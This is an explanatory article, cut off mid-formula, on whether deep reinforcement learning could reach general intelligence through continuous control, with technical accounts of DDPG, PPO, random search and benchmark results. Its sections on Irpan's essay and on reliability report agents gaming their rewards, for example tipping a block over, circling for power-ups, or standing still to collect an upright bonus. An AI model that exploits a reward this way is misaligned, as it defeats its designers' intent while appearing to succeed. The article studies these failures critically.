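# Deep reinforcement learning as a route to general intelligence, and the continuous-control argument

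## The argument and its terms

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a decision-making program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward. Reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, estimates future reward, or does both. Researchers have used the method on video games, board games, simulated bodies, robots and, more recently, language models.

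Some researchers have regarded deep reinforcement learning (RL) as a route to general intelligence. That term has no agreed definition, but a workable one is the ability to do most cognitive tasks that people can do, including new ones, without separate training for each. One argument for this route is that everything a person does physically comes down to moving muscles, and deep RL can in principle learn to move anything, so it can in principle learn to do whatever a person does. Most of the difficulty with this argument lies in its terms.

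### A leg that learns to hop

The hopper is a standard test problem in RL. The agent has to make a simulated one-legged figure travel forward without falling over. The figure is confined to a vertical plane and consists of a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot. The *Hopper* page of Gym, a library of such problems, credits the design to Erez, Tassa and Todorov, who worked on a planning method, not RL.

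Time advances in small steps. At each step the agent receives an observation, which for the hopper is a list of 11 numbers: the height of the torso, the angles of the torso and joints, and the speeds at which all of these and the body as a whole are moving. The agent responds with an action, three numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torques at the three joints. The simulator works out where the body goes next, and the agent receives its reward. In Gymnasium, the successor to Gym, this reward has three parts: a fixed bonus for staying upright, a term for forward speed and a small charge for effort. With the usual weights it comes to

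r = 1 + v − 0.001 × (a₁² + a₂² + a₃²)

where v is the forward speed in metres per second and the a's are the three torques. Since no torque setting can exceed 1 in size, effort never costs more than 0.003 per step. An attempt, or episode, lasts 1,000 steps in Gymnasium unless the hopper falls first. In the hopper source code of MushroomRL, another library, a fall means that the torso has dropped below 0.7 metres or tilted by more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees.

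The rule by which the agent chooses an action, given what it has observed, is its policy, which researchers write as π. For a deep RL agent the policy can simply be a neural network with 11 inputs and three outputs. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, with later rewards usually discounted, and the goal of training is a policy that makes the expected return as large as possible:

J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

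Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is the average over everything random, such as the starting position. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. MushroomRL sets it to 0.99 for the hopper, so a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

Changing the discount factor γ can change which policy counts as better at hopping. Suppose that one policy stands still for all 1,000 steps and another sprints at two metres per second and falls after 200. Leaving effort aside, the first collects 1,000 points without discounting and the second only 600. With γ at 0.99, the totals become about 100 and 260, so the sprinting policy scores higher.

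A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard formal model of such a task. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and rewards. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. The hopper fits this model well. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) point out in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* that when observations are incomplete, the agent may need the entire history of observations and actions to represent the state. A person in a conversation is in that position, because what to say now may depend on what somebody said ten minutes ago.

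How does the agent improve when nobody tells it the right torques? Many methods estimate a quantity Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards. Silver, in *Tutorial*, a set of slides from 2016 by the Google DeepMind researcher David Silver, gives the rule for adjusting the weights u of a policy network:

∂J/∂u = E[ (∂ log π(a | s, u) / ∂u) × Q(s, a) ]

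The agent tries actions and adjusts its weights to make those with a high expected return more probable. Over many episodes, actions that keep the hopper upright and moving replace the others.

### Continuous and discrete actions

The hopper's torques are real numbers, which makes hopping a continuous control task. An Atari game is a discrete task with 18 joystick and button positions, so an agent can estimate Q for each and pick the highest. No agent can estimate Q separately for every possible torque.

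Dividing each torque into a few settings does not solve the problem for larger bodies, Lillicrap and colleagues explain, because there are too many combinations. A human arm has seven degrees of freedom, so even three settings for each give 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, and eleven settings give more than 19 million. Their algorithm instead uses the slope of Q with respect to the action to determine which way to adjust each torque.

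Whether a task is discrete or continuous can depend on where one draws the boundary between the agent and its environment. A program that writes text makes a discrete choice of each word or fragment from a fixed list, while a person typing the same text uses continuous finger movements. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) count only the decision-making part as the agent and treat its body, if it has one, as part of the environment.

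### Other ways to train the same network

Trial and error is one way to get a hopping policy. Another is imitation learning, in which the designer records the torques of a hopper that already moves well and trains the network to copy them. Pretraining means training a network to predict a large body of data, usually text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, before any training on reward.

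Imitation and pretraining both supply a target for every output. Reward measures only how well the agent did, so the agent has to discover what would have worked better. Recordings and text also exist before training begins, whereas an RL agent generates its own data, so a hopper that always falls at step 20 gets no data about later steps. But an agent that learns from reward can outperform any recording, because it isn't trained to match one.

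Working systems often combine these methods. *DRL* (2021), a paper on robot control, proposes that a network first learn from data that a human trainer generates and then improve through RL. The pure form of the argument about general intelligence concerns only reward.

### The argument in five steps

1. For any task there is a reward whose maximisation amounts to doing the task.
2. A large enough neural network can represent a good policy for that task.
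3. Training on the reward will find such a policy.
4. What a person does is, physically, continuous control: the brain receives sensations and sends out graded commands to muscles.
5. Therefore deep RL leads to general intelligence.

The premise about reward goes back to Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, who stated it in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single-number signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold, but neither proves nor refutes the hypothesis. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward function cannot express a goal if two outcomes are impossible to compare, or if no amount of one good makes up for the loss of another. A clinic that would not give up patient confidentiality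 for any reduction in waiting times has a goal of the second kind.

Such cases probably do limited damage, because most everyday tasks allow trade-offs. A more practical problem is that the whole approach relies on the user to define the reward, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. Three terms were enough for the hopper, but nobody has a comparable formula for a tactful letter, and the premise guarantees only that a suitable reward exists.

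The premise about networks is the safest of the four. Mathematicians have shown that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy over a bounded range of inputs. The result does not establish how large the network must be or how to find the right weights.

The premise about movement comes from neuroscience. A University of Cambridge announcement of a public lecture by the neuroscientist Daniel Wolpert quotes him as saying that, apart from sweating, movement is the only way people can affect the world. The speaker's profile for his talk *The real reason for brains* (2011) extends the point to communication, since speech, sign language, gesture and writing all pass through the motor system. The idea goes back at least to the English neurophysiologist Charles Sherrington, who died in 1952. The web page *Charles Scott Sherrington* (2005) quotes him as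 saying that moving things is all mankind can do, whether the act is whispering or felling a forest. The exceptions are too small to undermine the premise. Lecture slides from University College Dublin's *Introduction to Cognitive Science* mention one, the brain's role in regulating hormones.

Wolpert, however, drew a different lesson from it, which was that movement is hard. He observed that computers could beat grandmasters at chess, but none could control a robot that handled a chess piece as deftly as a six-year-old can. He was explaining what brains are for, and did not claim that mastering movement would lead an artificial system to master everything else.

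### Who has made the argument

No one appears to have published the whole argument with the premise about movement included. The five steps are a reconstruction from related statements, so it would be wrong to attribute them to any one researcher.

Silver comes closest to making the continuous-control argument. In the conference slides *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Silver (2015) equated AI with RL and described the aim as a single agent that can solve any human-level task. A year later, his tutorial gave the formula "RL + DL = general intelligence", in which RL defines the objective and deep learning (DL) provides the mechanism. That covers the premises about reward, networks and training, but the tutorial lists the control of physical systems as just one example, alongside games and recommendations to users. In a June 2016 post also titled *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Silver put motor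 control at the low end of a range that runs up to "high-level cognitive tasks", whereas the continuous-control argument needs the whole range to be motor control.

Later statements leave the same gap. Silver, Singh and colleagues suggested in 2021 that powerful RL agents could be a solution to artificial general intelligence, but their definition of the problem allows discrete actions as well as continuous ones. *DRL*, the robotics paper, calls deep RL a general-purpose framework for AI and adds the abbreviation AGI. In the paper, this means that the framework does not depend on the application or the robot, which is a much smaller claim than general intelligence.

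### What "can solve" can mean

The claim that deep RL can solve a task has at least three meanings. The task may be representable, meaning that some setting of the network's parameters produces a good policy. It may be learnable, meaning that training would find such a policy. Or it may be feasible, meaning that training would find one with an obtainable amount of data and computing power.

The ability to represent any policy is far from enough to support the conclusion. A lookup table with one entry for every distinguishable situation can also represent any policy over those situations, and nobody regards lookup tables as a route to general intelligence.

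Learnability is a stronger requirement, and theory gives little assurance that it can be met. Q-learning, a classic method that estimates the value of each action under the best possible behaviour, converges on the right values if the agent stores them in a table. According to Silver's tutorial, it diverges with neural networks because successive experiences resemble one another and the learning targets shift as the network changes. Lillicrap and colleagues also acknowledge that convergence is no longer guaranteed with neural networks, but they found modifications that made learning stable enough in practice on more than 20 simulated physics tasks. That result does not necessarily extend to all other tasks.

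Benchmarks can make this evidence look more general than it is. *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) introduced a widely used set of continuous control problems. People could not play these tasks to check them, as they can with Atari games, so the tasks were tested by running learning agents on each one and adjusting the designs. The benchmark includes only tasks that at least one agent had solved, and the rest went into a separate set. This is a sensible way to build a test, but because the tasks were chosen this way, a high score cannot show that deep RL solves continuous control tasks in general.

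Even learnability proves less than it seems to if the training budget is unlimited, because drawing network weights at random and testing each draw would also find a good policy eventually. Deep RL could still differ from blind search in how much experience it needs. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, granted that a good RL system should in principle be great at everything, yet put the experience needed for simple simulated bodies at 100,000 to 10 million steps. For the hopper, that would equal 100 to 10,000 full episodes. These are easy to run in a simulator, but a physical leg would have to survive the falls.

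### What "any task" can mean

"Deep RL can solve any task" might mean that for each task, some training run produces an agent that can do it. Or it might mean that one agent can do all the tasks. Most early successes were of the first, weaker kind. In his 2016 post, Silver reported that DeepMind had used a general method to train separate agents for 50 Atari games, and that they reached human level in almost half. Lillicrap and colleagues also kept the algorithm, network structure and settings the same across their physics tasks, which shows that the training method was general.

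Freethink, in *DeepMind’s virtual playground suggests path to general AI*, called training a separate specialist for every task possible in theory but not feasible, given the data and time it would require. Such a collection would also have no specialist for a task its designers did not foresee, while people can handle tasks that nobody prepared them for.

Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2017) made one of the early attempts at the stronger kind in *The Intentional Unintentional Agent*, training one agent on several continuous control tasks simultaneously. It learned faster than agents trained on a single task, and it solved some tasks on which the single-task version failed completely. So training on many tasks can make each of them easier to learn. Still, the agent had trained on the tasks it solved, whereas general intelligence includes the ability to solve new ones.

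A defender of the argument can reply that all tasks can be combined into one. The observation includes an instruction, drawn at random from everything that people ask of one another, and the agent gets a reward for carrying it out. This combination is itself a task, so if every task has a successful training run, the combined task has one too, and that run produces a single agent that can carry out all the instructions.

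This argument is logically valid, but it depends on one enormous task that bundles many others. Every part of the bundle needs a reward, and training must find the policy with feasible resources. The bundle must also be varied enough for the agent to handle instructions it has never met. Learning to control a hopping leg provides very little evidence that these conditions can be met. The step to general intelligence therefore needs the strong reading of both phrases, in which a single agent can take on new tasks and be trained with feasible resources.

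### The language puzzle

Speaking means controlling the breath, tongue and lips, and typing means controlling the fingers. If both are continuous control, deep RL should have been able to learn them as it learned to run. But the achievements in Silver's 2016 post include Atari games, Go, poker and a simulated humanoid that runs a slalom in 54 dimensions, but not conversation. Agents that learned from reward alone did far worse at language than at movement, and the systems that eventually wrote fluent prose had first learned to predict text.

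The movements can hardly be the obstacle. Pressing keys one at a time takes much less coordination than running a slalom, and an engineer could build a machine to do it without any learning. The hard part is choosing which keys to press. The premise about movement is true of typing but doesn't cover that choice, so the explanation has to come from another part of the argument. Perhaps nobody could write a usable reward for good language, or training could not find the policy even with a usable reward, or finding it would have taken more experience than anyone could provide.

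## 2013 to 2019: learning to control simulated bodies

Between 2013 and 2019, deep RL went from playing Atari games to controlling simulated bodies and then a physical robot hand. This work provided most of the early support for the premise that training on a reward will find a good policy. The strength of that support depends on how hard the tasks were and how much experience the agents needed.

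### DQN and its limits

In 2013 Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that learned to play Atari games from the images on the screen. A 2015 version reached human level on many of the games. The network takes in screen images and outputs an estimate of Q for each joystick and button position. The agent usually picks the position with the highest estimate and occasionally tries a random one.

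During training, each estimate moves towards a target. Suppose that action a in state s earned reward r and led to state s′. The target for Q(s, a) is then

y = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over all the actions a′ available in the new state. In other words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

Before DQN, researchers generally believed that large neural networks were too unstable to learn such values. Lillicrap and colleagues credit DQN's success to two changes. DQN stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, so the network does not see long runs of almost identical frames. It also computes the targets with a separate copy of the network, so the targets do not shift after every update.

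With continuous actions such as torques, the program can't list every action and pick the one with the highest value. It would have to search for the best combination of real numbers at every time step, which is too slow to be practical with a large network. Limiting each joint to a few settings doesn't help much. Three settings per joint, which gave 2,187 combinations for an arm, give more than ten billion for a humanoid with 21 joints, like the one in *DeepMind Control Suite*. An agent could try only a tiny fraction of these. A coarse list also discards useful information, such as the fact that nearly equal torques usually have nearly equal effects.

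### How DDPG works

Lillicrap and colleagues avoided computing the maximum with an algorithm called deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). It extends a 2014 method that David Silver and others had tested on small problems and a simulated octopus arm.

DDPG trains two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor, written μ, is the policy, which takes in a state and outputs an action. The critic takes in a state and an action and outputs an estimate of Q. For the Gym hopper, the critic would have 14 inputs: the 11 observed numbers and the three torques. The actor learns to output the best torques directly, so DDPG doesn't search for them.

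At each time step the actor outputs an action, and the program adds random noise to it so that the agent tries slightly different actions. The noise at each step resembles the noise at the step before, because independent jolts to a body with inertia would largely cancel out, whereas a sustained push moves the leg somewhere new. The program then stores the state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer that holds the latest million steps.

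Next, the program draws 64 of these records at random and computes a target for each:

y = r + γ Q′(s′, μ′(s′))

This is the DQN target, except that it uses the value of the actor's chosen action instead of the maximum value over all actions. Q′ and μ′ are target networks, which are slowly updated copies of the critic and actor. Suppose a step earned a reward of 2 and the target networks' estimate for the next state is 150. With γ at 0.99, the target is 2 + 148.5 = 150.5. If the critic's estimate was 140, training raises it slightly toward 150.5. The critic thus learns partly from estimates, but each target also includes one real reward.

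The actor's update runs through the critic. For each sampled state, the program works out how the critic's estimate would change if each torque rose slightly, and then how each of the actor's weights θ affects those torques. By the chain rule, multiplying the two gives the direction in which to change the weights:

∂J/∂θ ≈ average of [ ∂Q(s, a)/∂a at a = μ(s) ] × [ ∂μ(s)/∂θ ]

If the critic's estimate rises with more torque at the knee, the actor's weights shift to produce more torque there. The method therefore depends heavily on the critic, because a wrong slope in its estimate shifts the actor's weights in the wrong direction. Lillicrap and colleagues compared the critic's estimates with actual returns and found them accurate for a pendulum and for a pole balanced on a cart. The estimates were less accurate on harder tasks, but the agent still learned good policies there.

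Finally, each update moves the target networks 0.1% of the way towards the networks they copy. At that rate, a target network needs about 700 updates to close half of a fixed gap. This slows learning, but without the delay the critic's training targets would move with every change to its own weights.

DDPG can learn from buffer records that earlier versions of the actor produced, so it can use the same experience many times. Methods that learn only from the current policy have to discard old data and collect more.

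### What DDPG learned

The tests covered swinging up poles, reaching, grasping, hitting a puck and several kinds of running, all in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Each task had five training runs of at most 2.5 million steps. Scores were scaled so that random actions got 0 and a planning algorithm with full access to the simulated physics got 1. The planner looked no more than 0.6 seconds ahead, so a policy could score above 1 without being perfect.

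| Task | Joint readings: average | Joint readings: best run | Camera images: average | Camera images: best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| Running cheetah | 0.90 | 1.21 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Two-legged walker | 0.71 | 1.57 | 0.94 | 1.48 |
| Puck striking | 0.30 | 1.74 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Two poles in series on a cart | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.64 |

These were strong results for a single algorithm with fixed settings. The target networks mattered a great deal. Without them, the 2014 method averaged only 0.08 on the hopper, even with a replay buffer added. The new algorithm learned nearly all the tasks with about a twentieth of the experience that DQN needed on Atari.

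However, results varied widely between runs. The best run learned to hop from camera images almost as well as the planner, but the average was barely better than random. In Torcs, a car-racing game, some runs learned to complete a circuit and others learned nothing sensible.

### PPO and SAC

Two later algorithms became standard. One was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from 2017, which was designed to prevent a single large update from ruining a working policy. It builds on trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO uses the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. In its best-known form, it removes any incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band around 1. This made it easier to implement than TRPO.

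Soft actor-critic (SAC), from 2018, keeps DDPG's replay buffer and critic but uses a policy that samples actions from a learned distribution. Its objective rewards both return and randomness in the policy, so the agent keeps exploring instead of settling on the first behavior that works.

### Irpan's objections

By 2018 many videos showed simulated figures running, and newcomers were trying the methods on their own problems. Alex Irpan, then working on robot learning at Google, argued in his essay that the videos were misleading.

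Irpan's first complaint was about how much experience the agents needed. He was astounded by the number of steps it took to train even simple simulated bodies, given that the agent received exact joint positions and did not have to interpret images. On Atari, Rainbow, an improved DQN, needed about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to match people on the median game, though most people pick up these games in minutes. A DeepMind project that taught simulated figures to run over obstacles used 64 workers for more than 100 hours, or about 6,400 processor-hours if each worker was one processor, as Irpan assumed.

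He compared this with a planning method from 2012 that controlled similar bodies in nearly real time without any training. He acknowledged that the comparison was unequal, because the planner could use the simulator to predict the result of any action and the learning agent could not. Still, it illustrates a drawback of generality, since an algorithm with no built-in knowledge of its task has to learn from experience what an engineer could have supplied.

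He also gave examples of rewards that failed to capture what the designer wanted. In one project, a simulated arm had to stack a red block on a blue one. Part of the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent learned to tip the block over, which raised that face without lifting the block. In a boat-racing game, an agent scored more points by circling to collect power-ups than by finishing the race.

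Rewarding only the finished result is the obvious remedy, but an agent that starts with random movements may never stack a block by accident, and then it has nothing to learn from. The designer has to choose between a reward that is easy to learn from but open to exploitation and one that is accurate but gives almost no guidance. This is a serious difficulty for the general argument, which depends on rewards that an agent can learn from.

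Even a sound reward can lead to poor behaviour. In one run Irpan described, HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner rewarded for its forward speed, learned to slide along on its back. He guessed that it had first found that falling forward earned some reward, then that a flip earned slightly more, and that from there it was easier to learn to move upside down than to get up and run.

Irpan's last complaint was that results depended on the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the network's initial weights. He trained ten agents to balance a pendulum, one of the easiest continuous tasks available, using identical settings and different seeds. Three failed, and he wrote that this counted as working by the standards of the field.

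Irpan said that he had deliberately collected failures, and some of his stories came second-hand from colleagues, so the essay cannot show how often deep RL fails. He did not think the problems were permanent and expected to judge deep RL more favourably in a few years. His complaints describe the field in 2018. One of them, that agents overfit to the exact environment they train in, became its own research subject once others began testing agents on new game levels.

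### How reliable were the results?

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) had already measured some of these effects in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They tested four algorithms, including DDPG, PPO and TRPO, mainly on Gym's Hopper and HalfCheetah, changing one factor at a time. Most comparisons used five random seeds, and those between networks and codebases ran for two million training steps.

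Results depended heavily on network size and on which implementation of an algorithm was used. PPO averaged a return of 2,790 on the hopper when its policy network had two hidden layers of 64 units, but only 61 when the layers had 400 and 300 units. Larger networks were not worse in general, and Henderson and colleagues thought PPO might need different settings to work with one. Three published programs meant to implement the same algorithm, TRPO, averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah with the same settings.

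In their best-known experiment, they trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms, and a statistical test of the difference gave p = 0.0016. But ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so a researcher who looks for a striking split will probably find one, and Irpan read the result as something that careful selection can produce. The experiment shows that five runs can mislead, but not how often they do. An overlapping team, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, had raised similar concerns a month earlier in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017).

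A high return did not always mean the agent had learned the task. On Gym's hopper, DDPG often learned only to stay upright and collect the bonus for doing so until time ran out. In a swimming task, agents could earn about 130 points by curling up and flailing. A learning curve would show steady progress in both cases.

Unreliable training makes it hard to tell which algorithm is better, but it does not make a task unlearnable. If three runs in ten fail and simulated runs are easy to repeat, the researcher can keep the best of the other seven. Irpan made the same point about companies, which can deploy whichever trained system performs best and discard the rest. Selecting the best run works only if someone can train repeatedly and check the results before the agent has to perform. This limits its relevance to the argument about general intelligence, because it is much less useful for an agent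 that has to learn unfamiliar tasks by itself.

### Random search

A more damaging result came from a much simpler method. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) looked for the simplest algorithm that could solve the standard locomotion tasks. They replaced the neural network with linear policies, in which each torque is a weighted sum of the current observations. The Gym hopper has 11 observations and 3 torques, so such a policy needs 33 weights, compared with about 130,000 parameters in DDPG's networks.

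To find the weights, the program starts with all of them at zero and picks a random direction δ in which to change them. It runs one episode with the weights moved slightly in that direction and another with them moved the opposite way. If the first episode earns more, the weights shift towards δ, and if the second earns more, they shift away from it. The program averages over many directions before each update:

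M ← M + (α / bσ) × Σ (r₊ − r₋) δ

M is the table of weights, α is the step size, r₊ and r₋ are the total rewards of the two episodes, and b is the number of directions used. σ is the standard deviation of the rewards from those directions, and it keeps the steps from becoming too large as rewards grow. The full method, augmented random search (ARS), also rescales the observations and ignores the least promising directions. The basic procedure is at least 50 years old. It has no critic and does not try to work out which action earned which reward.

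Mania and colleagues compared the highest average reward that each method reached within a fixed number of steps:

| Task | Steps | ARS | SAC | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 million | 3,306 | about 3,000 | about 1,100 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 million | 5,024 | about 11,500 | about 6,500 |
| Walker2d | 5 million | 4,205 | about 3,500 | about 1,600 |
| Ant | 10 million | 2,072 | about 2,500 | about 200 |

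Random search was thus competitive, though not uniformly better. SAC's reward on HalfCheetah was more than twice that of ARS. In a separate comparison after one million steps, ARS beat PPO on three tasks but reached only 894 on Walker2d, against about 3,500 for PPO. On a simulated humanoid, the hardest task in the set, ARS eventually reached 11,600, the highest reward that Mania and colleagues could find in the literature. Training was also fast, with half of 100 runs reaching a reward of 6,000 on the humanoid within 21 minutes on a machine with 48 processors, while TRPO took about a day on modern hardware.

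The comparison has some weaknesses. Mania and colleagues read most of the deep RL figures off published graphs, and they tuned ARS on the same three seeds that they used to report its scores. During training, they also removed the bonus for staying upright, because with it ARS tended to find policies that stood still. A humanoid that only stands for 1,000 steps collects almost 5,000 points. The final scores include the bonus, but the other methods had trained with it. In a tougher test with 100 new seeds, ARS found successful policies about 70% of the time on every task except Walker2d, where it did so 20% of the time. Some of the humanoids hopped on one leg or walked backwards.

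*Exploration in Action Space* (2020) suggests that a method as crude as random search did so well because it had a much smaller space to search. The paper gives an example in which a search over policy parameters has 17 dimensions and a search over actions has 6,000. Similarly, random search has only 33 weights to adjust for the hopper, whereas an agent that varies its actions has three torques to vary on each of 1,000 steps, or 3,000 numbers per episode.

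The result implies that the standard tasks were easy in that a fixed weighted sum of the current sensor readings is enough to make an unstable simulated body run. Such a policy has no memory and does no planning, and it needs no perception because the simulator supplies the joint angles and speeds directly. Deep RL's success on these tasks is therefore little evidence that it could learn behaviour that depends on memory, planning or perception, all of which general intelligence needs.

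This conclusion has limits. DDPG also learned some of its tasks from camera images, and a weighted sum of pixel values would hardly be enough for that. SAC's lead on HalfCheetah suggests that the more elaborate methods had some advantage too. The result also partly helps the argument, since it means that even a very primitive form of trial and error can find a working gait. But it supports trial and error in general much more than it supports deep networks.

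Mania and colleagues also tested ARS on a classic control problem with a known best solution. A program that estimated the system's dynamics from data and then calculated a controller needed orders of magnitude less experience than ARS. Mania and colleagues concluded that the field should put more effort into methods that learn a model of the system.

### Which tasks entered the benchmark

The DeepMind Control Suite, released in January 2018, had harder tasks and more consistent scoring, with a maximum score of 1,000 for every benchmark task. The main benchmark included only tasks that some agent had already solved, so the excluded tasks help show what agents could not yet do.

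The main set includes balancing one pole on a cart, but not two or three poles joined end to end. It also includes using a simulated arm to bring a ball to a target. The extra set contains three related tasks (putting the ball into a basket, moving a peg to a target and inserting a peg into a slot) as well as stacking boxes. Difficulty was not the only reason for leaving out a task; one classic problem is missing because its rewards have no upper limit.

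One excluded task tests memory rather than coordination. The agent pushes a point towards a target with two controls, but the effect of each control changes at random from one episode to the next. A person given a computer mouse with scrambled directions would make a few test movements and adjust. *DeepMind Control Suite* explains that an agent without memory cannot solve this task, however long it trains, because the right action depends on what happened earlier in the episode. The easy version, where the controls always work the same way, is one of the simplest tasks in the suite.

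Whether a task entered the benchmark could depend on a single algorithm. On the ball-carrying task, DDPG averaged 0.6 points out of 1,000 after 100 million steps, and A3C, another common method, averaged 0.4. D4PG, an extension of DDPG that collects experience with 32 copies of the agent at once, averaged 896. Without D4PG, that task might well have gone into the extra set too. Agents were solving more tasks as algorithms improved, and a defender of the argument could reasonably expect this to continue, but scores on tasks that agents could already solve do little to test that forecast.

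The paper that introduced the suite called control of the physical world an integral part of general intelligence and arguably a prerequisite for it. The continuous-control argument requires a different claim, that mastering control is sufficient for general intelligence. The paper also treated language and board games as "symbolic domains", separate from physical tasks, whereas the argument depends on treating speech and writing as movement.

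### The reply from scale

The early agents may have looked weak only because they had trained on too little experience. Irpan doubted that better hardware would fix everything, but he agreed that it would help, because sample efficiency matters less when simulators run faster. In 2019, three large projects tested how much scale could achieve.

The first was OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. In 2017 OpenAI had built an agent for a much smaller version of the game, with one player per side, the same character for both and a fixed plan for buying equipment. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions in two straight games of the team version, although players could choose from only a small part of the game's characters. It learned with PPO by playing against itself. OpenAI estimated that it accumulated about 45,000 years of play in ten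 months, compared with a little over two years for a professional who had played for 20,000 hours.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, reached the top league in 2019 and ranked above 99.8% of active players. DeepMind reported that each agent in an early version played up to 200 years of games in two weeks. AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games and then improved by playing against a league of other agents, so it is evidence for combining imitation with RL more than for pure trial and error.

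The Rubik's cube hand, which OpenAI presented in October 2019, comes closest to the continuous-control argument. A policy trained only in simulation moved the fingers of a physical robot hand to turn the faces of a cube. It accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience while the program kept varying properties such as friction and cube size, so that the real hand would be just one more variation. The hand succeeded 60% of the time with scrambles that needed 15 turns and 20% of the time with the most difficult scrambles, which needed 26. A conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and the learned policy handled only the movements.

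These systems show that deep RL can do more than control hoppers and pendulums. PPO was used in 2017 to train simulated figures to run, and two years later, with vastly more experience and a larger network, it trained a system that beat the world champions at Dota 2. The game involves hidden information, teamwork and plans that take many minutes to produce results, and a policy that only computed a weighted sum of sensor readings would play it poorly.

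They are a weaker answer on feasibility. Irpan had listed conditions that make deep RL more likely to work, including almost unlimited experience, a clear reward that the agent cannot exploit, and a way to learn by playing against itself. Both video games met all of these conditions. The hand had no opponent, but it had a simulator and a result that a program could check. Without the simulator, even a thousand physical hands running continuously would have needed 13 years to collect the same experience, and they would have worn out long before then.

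## 2015 to 2022: trial and error on language tasks

Writing fits the formal model of RL about as well as a control task like hopping does. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and an action is the choice of the next token. The environment only adds that token to the text, and there is no robot that could fall over or wear out. When the text is finished, the agent receives a reward based on the text's quality. Yet in the main experiments between 2015 and 2022, RL improved a network's writing only if the network had first learned to predict human-written text.

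### Too many possible texts

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) trained networks to write headlines, translate German into English and caption photographs. Its method built on REINFORCE, an RL algorithm from 1992. The network writes a text one word at a time, drawing each word from its own probabilities. REINFORCE then makes the chosen words more probable if the finished text scores better than expected, and less probable if it scores worse.

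A vocabulary of about 10,000 words allows about 10⁴⁰ possible 10-word sentences and 10¹²⁰ possible 30-word sentences. Ranzato and colleagues never got REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time when it started from random weights, so they reported no scores for that setup.

Suppose, for example, that a question has only one right answer, ten tokens long, and that the network chooses from 50,000 tokens, about as many as GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in 2020. There are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible answers. A machine that tried a trillion of them every second would need about 3 × 10²⁷ years to try them all. Until the network produces the right answer, every attempt gets a reward of zero, so the rewards give no information about how to improve the policy.

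A task can be learnable even when the number of possible episodes is enormous. An episode of the hopper involves 3,000 torque choices, and even with only three settings for each there would be about 10¹⁴³¹ different episodes. The agent can still learn because it receives a reward at every step and because a slightly better torque usually earns a slightly higher return. Tokens have no such ordering, so no gradual change turns "yes" into "no", and in the example an answer with nine correct tokens out of ten earns the same zero as gibberish. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) drew a similar contrast in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. RL researchers had mostly studied short lists of actions or continuous actions with few dimensions, whereas a translation model chooses from a whole vocabulary and almost every possible sentence is wrong.

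Pretraining makes a correct answer more likely. If a pretrained network gives each correct token a probability of 0.6, it produces the whole ten-token answer with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about once in 165 attempts, which is often enough for RL to work with. Ranzato and colleagues described the same effect in terms of perplexity, roughly the number of words over which a network spreads its probability at each step. An untrained network spreads it over nearly all 10,000 words in the vocabulary, and a good one trained on their data spread it over about 50.

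Their method, MIXER, therefore started with a network already trained to predict the next word in human-written examples. They then used RL for only the last two or three words of each sentence and continued prediction training on the rest. In each later round they used RL for a few more words, until it covered the whole sentence. Mixing the two kinds of training from a random start, without this gradual shift, did not work.

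| Task | Measure | Prediction training only | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 16.22 |
| Translation | BLEU | 17.74 | 20.73 |
| Photo captions | BLEU | 27.8 | 29.16 |

Both measures compare the output with a human-written reference text. BLEU counts how many of the output's word sequences, up to four words long, also occur in the reference. ROUGE-2 counts how many of the reference's pairs of adjacent words also occur in the output. The gains of one to three points were useful, but before RL began, the network had already learned most of what it could do.

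### How much one reward can teach

A single reward at the end also carries little information. In the example, each attempt by the pretrained network is right with probability p = 0.006 and wrong otherwise. The average information in such an outcome is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

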